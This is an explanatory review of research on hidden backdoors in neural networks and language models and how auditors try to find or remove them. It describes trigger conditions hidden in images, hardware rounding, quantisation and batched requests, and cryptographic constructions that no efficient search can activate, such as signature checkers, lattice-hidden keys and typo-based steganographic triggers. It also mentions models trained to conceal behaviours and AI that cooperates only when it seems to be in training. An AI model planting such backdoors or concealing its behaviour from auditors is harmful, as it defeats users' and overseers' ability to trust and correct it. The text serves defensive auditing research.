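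The agent's success depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

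Real cases could be harder still. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. A developer who mixed the behaviour into a long and varied training run might leave fainter traces. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent identified all three saboteur models and cleared both benign ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

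### Objects and scenes as conditions

For images, the condition that triggers the behaviour might be a red umbrella or a dog on a beach. There is much less evidence for images than for text, and Jindal and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of attack on CLIP.

A mask and pattern can't represent "a dog on a beach", so a search would have to activate the backdoor with some other pattern, which would probably look like noise. The auditor would then know that the model can misbehave without knowing that beaches are involved.

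An alternative is to show the suspect model and a matched reference model a large collection of ordinary photographs and look for kinds of scene on which they differ. This would extend activation-matched finetuning to images, but its original evaluation covered only text models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Rare combinations would be a problem for any such collection. If a condition requires two objects that appear independently, each in one photograph in 1,000, only one photograph in a million satisfies it on average. A collection of 100,000 photographs would probably contain no example. It would contain about 100 photographs of each object alone, but these could reveal the condition only if partial matches also stand out in images.

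### Conditions outside the input

Some backdoors respond to the machine that runs the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different chips add in different orders. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, give an example of a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 chip returned 0.99999994, and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905.

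Such differences are normally harmless, but they can decide the label of an image that lies very close to the boundary between two classes. Möller and colleagues altered ImageNet classifiers to place a chosen image so close to a boundary that it received different labels on two chips. Across three networks and five Nvidia set-ups, the attack succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts on average, except for one pair of set-ups that produced identical results on one network. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

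The image carries no added pattern, so trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct. An auditor using a chip that doesn't trigger the attack could test the exact image the attacker chose and still see the correct label. But the attack is much narrower than a sticker that works on any stop sign, because it affects only images chosen in advance. Its success rate fell as the number of chosen images rose, staying above 50% for up to four.

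This kind of backdoor is also easy to remove. One more step of training on clean data cut the success rate to 6% or less. Changing the batch size or using lower numerical precision was less reliable. The owner can therefore disable the backdoor without finding it, if they are willing to change the model.

Language models can behave differently across machines too. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, a greeting made a coding agent open the calculator when its model ran on a Mac. With the same weight files on an A100, the agent only replied politely. Unlike the A100, the Mac rounded certain extremely small numbers to zero.

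Compression can have a similar effect. Many users quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits. Rounding the weights 0.49 and 0.51 to whole numbers, for example, turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1. Möller and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which the hidden behaviour appears only after quantisation, and another that uses the compiler, the software that prepares a model for a particular machine. An auditor who searches the original model would do so while the backdoor is still inactive.

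The condition that triggers a hidden behaviour can be another user's request. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* shows that an attacker who can change a model's architecture can make one user's request control the answers to others in the batch. An auditor who sends one request at a time would not see this behaviour.

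The defence proposed there analyses the model's computation to prove whether one request can affect another, rather than searching for inputs. It found more than 200 models on the public repository Hugging Face that leak information between requests by accident, because of a form of quantisation that adjusts to the data in the batch. For chips, compilers and compressed weights, an auditor can at least repeat the tests on the exact files, software and hardware that users will run, and again whenever any of them changes.

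## Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A better optimizer or a better guess at the target might have helped in most of the failed searches described so far. Cryptography lets an attacker build backdoors that neither would help find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### A gate with a 128-bit key

Suppose an attacker adds a gate to an image classifier. The gate reads the lowest bit of each of 128 chosen pixel values, where a change is invisible, and compares these bits with a secret key. If all 128 match, the classifier outputs the attacker's label. Otherwise it gives its usual answer.

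A random guess opens the gate with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 11 trillion years. Gradient descent doesn't help, because the gate gives the same output for an input with 127 correct bits as for one with none, so its contribution to the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gate therefore creates no region around the trigger where the loss slopes toward it, while Gradient Shaping only narrows that region.

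With a gate this simple, anyone who has the weights can read the password stored in them, as Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. An auditor who found the gate could also search for the password by maximizing the gate's internal count of matching bits, which rises with every correct bit.

The attacker can keep the key out of the weights by using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The gate would apply the function to the input's bits and compare the result with a stored value. Websites protect passwords in a similar way, by storing only the function's output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

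### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined these backdoors precisely in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The supplier secretly sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

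The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a model came from the honest training procedure or the supplier's. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, so an attacker can make detection impractical by using a longer key.

A black-box auditor can only query the model, while a white-box auditor also has its complete description, including the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can still run every query-only test. Trigger inversion normally needs the weights to compute gradients, so a black-box guarantee wouldn't rule out detection by this method.

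### A backdoor that checks signatures

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses digital signatures, in which one key signs a message and a second key lets anyone check the signature. The attacker builds the checking key into the model and keeps the signing key.

The model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, the message. If it is, the model gives the output that the message specifies. Each message needs its own signature, so there is no universal trigger to find. Someone who intercepts triggered inputs can't use them to make a new one.

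Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an auditor who can only query the model can't detect this backdoor. More importantly for trigger inversion, they also prove that even an auditor with all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. That auditor might still notice the signature checker in the weights and reject the model without finding an input that activates the backdoor.

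Further training might not remove the backdoor. Ordinary inputs fail the signature check, so in most natural versions of the construction the weights inside the checker receive no gradient and don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network of simple threshold units so that gradient descent changes none of its weights. The new network runs three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight in one copy can't alter the vote, so every gradient is zero.

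*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classification that worked in experiments, though checking signatures added significant computation.

### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues used a much narrower class of models, random Fourier feature networks, to hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights. These networks have one hidden layer, in which each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for an input x. The weights g and the shift b are random, and training adjusts only the output layer.

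The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, plus some number of whole periods:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's output. To anyone without k, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient test that could distinguish the two would also solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The proof holds even if the auditor has the training data and can confirm that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that algorithm uses.

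A similar construction hides a backdoor in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. That is, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden direction that involves only a few variables and along which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

Neither proof covers the networks people normally use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that both proofs require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what a clean model looks like. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who has the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k.

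People other than the attacker may also be able to change the answer of a network with an undetectable backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without k can efficiently find adversarial examples for the Fourier network that are stronger than the backdoor's. An input search might therefore succeed, but it should succeed just as well on a clean network, so its success wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

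### Backdoors in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller set of m numbers. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

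The attacker again has a secret vector, but adding it to an input leaves the output almost unchanged. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the team added such a vector to a picture of an ankle boot. In the network's representation, the altered picture was much closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot was. The backdoor could hide a large change from a system meant to detect one, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a label.

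If m is small enough compared with n, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell the backdoored model from an honest one by examining the weights. Honest models of this kind almost always contain such vectors by chance. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one, and under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody else can efficiently find a comparable pair of inputs.

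Two other papers from 2026 study more ordinary image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* combines an undetectability result for pre-trained classifiers, based on sparse principal component analysis, with extensive experiments. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* places the backdoor in a classifier's internal representations and, by their account, reports resistance to several defences applied after training. This evidence is experimental and does not prove that the backdoor evades all efficient tests.

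### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis and colleagues cover a far wider range of models by assuming that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks, for example to protect trade secrets. The attacker converts a trained network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT operations, adds a gate, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. An honest supplier follows the same steps without adding the gate.

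The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically on every input. A clean circuit and a backdoored one behave differently on some inputs, so the proof needs an intermediate step.

The gate stores a number generated pseudorandomly from a secret seed, and it opens only for an input containing a seed that produces that number. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the stored number has 256. If the attacker had stored a truly random number instead, almost certainly no seed would produce it, since seeds can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. The gate would then never open, and the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable.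 Since nobody can efficiently tell the random number from the generated one either, the backdoored model is also indistinguishable from the clean model.

An attacker can hide the seed in the lowest bits of an image's pixel values. Text has no such bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, a way to hide a message inside ordinary text. They suggest using typos, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. Correcting a prompt's spelling would destroy this trigger, and adding noise to an image would destroy one hidden in its pixels. Kalavasis and colleagues expect that attackers could modify the method to survive these defences.

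Kalavasis and colleagues don't discuss vision-language models, but an image would have ample space for a trigger. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and the lowest bit of each could hold part of the trigger.

They call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical because this kind of obfuscation is so inefficient, and they also object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor could also refuse to approve obfuscated models.

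Draguns and colleagues instead use compiled transformer components to build cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that no efficient attacker can elicit the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but that the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. As with the signature backdoor, an auditor might therefore find signs of tampering but have no efficient way to activate the behaviour.

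### When a defender can recognise the trigger

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor in advance might still catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an ordinary function, then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

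The random choice of trigger matters because attackers who learned the trigger before choosing the two functions could start with a function that already behaved oddly on it and remove that behavior. The defender could not then tell which version was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the labelled sample and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most about a 20% chance of including any input the attacker altered. The defender can make the test reliable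 by repeating it with fresh samples and taking a majority vote.

A 128-bit gate changes the model's output on such a tiny share of inputs that it would easily meet this condition, even in a very flexible class of functions. However, the general version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable.

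Defenders don't always need learning to detect a trigger. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 40 questions deep receives one input in 2⁴⁰. If the attacker changes the label of very few inputs, the trigger must usually reach a very deep leaf. The defender can therefore check the depth of the leaf each input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

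Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network, even when the defender has the trigger. A defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

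### Who could plant these backdoors

Each of these attackers chooses the weights, designs the architecture or controls the random numbers used in training. A dishonest supplier can do all three, and anyone who uploads a model to a public repository can at least choose its weights. Someone who only contributes poisoned training data can't use these constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably doesn't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can find traces of it in a network's features.

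Backdoors learned from ordinary poisoning also tend to activate on variants of their triggers, which makes them easier to search for. But no theorem guarantees that a search will find a learned backdoor, and many of the searches on language and vision-language models failed even though the backdoors used no cryptography.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it appears to be in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. An auditor with access to the training data and the whole training process might still find the trigger.

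Nobody appears to have demonstrated a white-box undetectable backdoor in a working CLIP-type or generative vision-language model. The signature backdoor is closer to practical use, but it adds a checker to the model. If the suspect model is a modified version of a public release, comparing the two could expose the checker.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

InverTune's repair starts from a recovered trigger, so it can't help against a backdoor that no search can activate. Some other defences don't require finding the backdoor or its trigger.

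If a supplier provides only computing power, the buyer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier used them and followed the agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training. This approach also doesn't help when the buyer relies on the supplier's expertise.

They also analyse smoothing, the method SmoothInv uses of averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, it barely changes the averaged output. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

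*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a better approach, which is to remove backdoors without detecting them, as washing one's hands removes germs. It starts from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 4, the user picks a random digit, say 8, and asks the program for 3 + 8, which gives 1, and 4 − 8, which gives 6. The program then adds 1 and 6 to get 7. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random digits and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

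Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models that predict a number, when the true relationship is close to linear. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input, then extrapolates from the two answers to get a prediction for that input. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the model is probably accurate there. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the predictions. The method needs no labelled data or access to the weights, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the input.

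The corrected prediction is guaranteed to be close to one that doesn't depend on the attacker's choices. But extending the line magnifies errors. For an input of 1,000 numbers, guaranteeing that the corrected prediction stays within a given error requires the suspect model's error to be 20,000 times smaller on most inputs in the basic version. A second version magnifies errors less, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

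They prove similar results for relationships close to a polynomial. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. These results require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check by testing it on a few labelled examples. The true relationship must also have the right form, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main results. Photographs are nothing like uniformly random pixels, and there is no known reason for correct answers to questions about them to follow a linear or polynomial formula.
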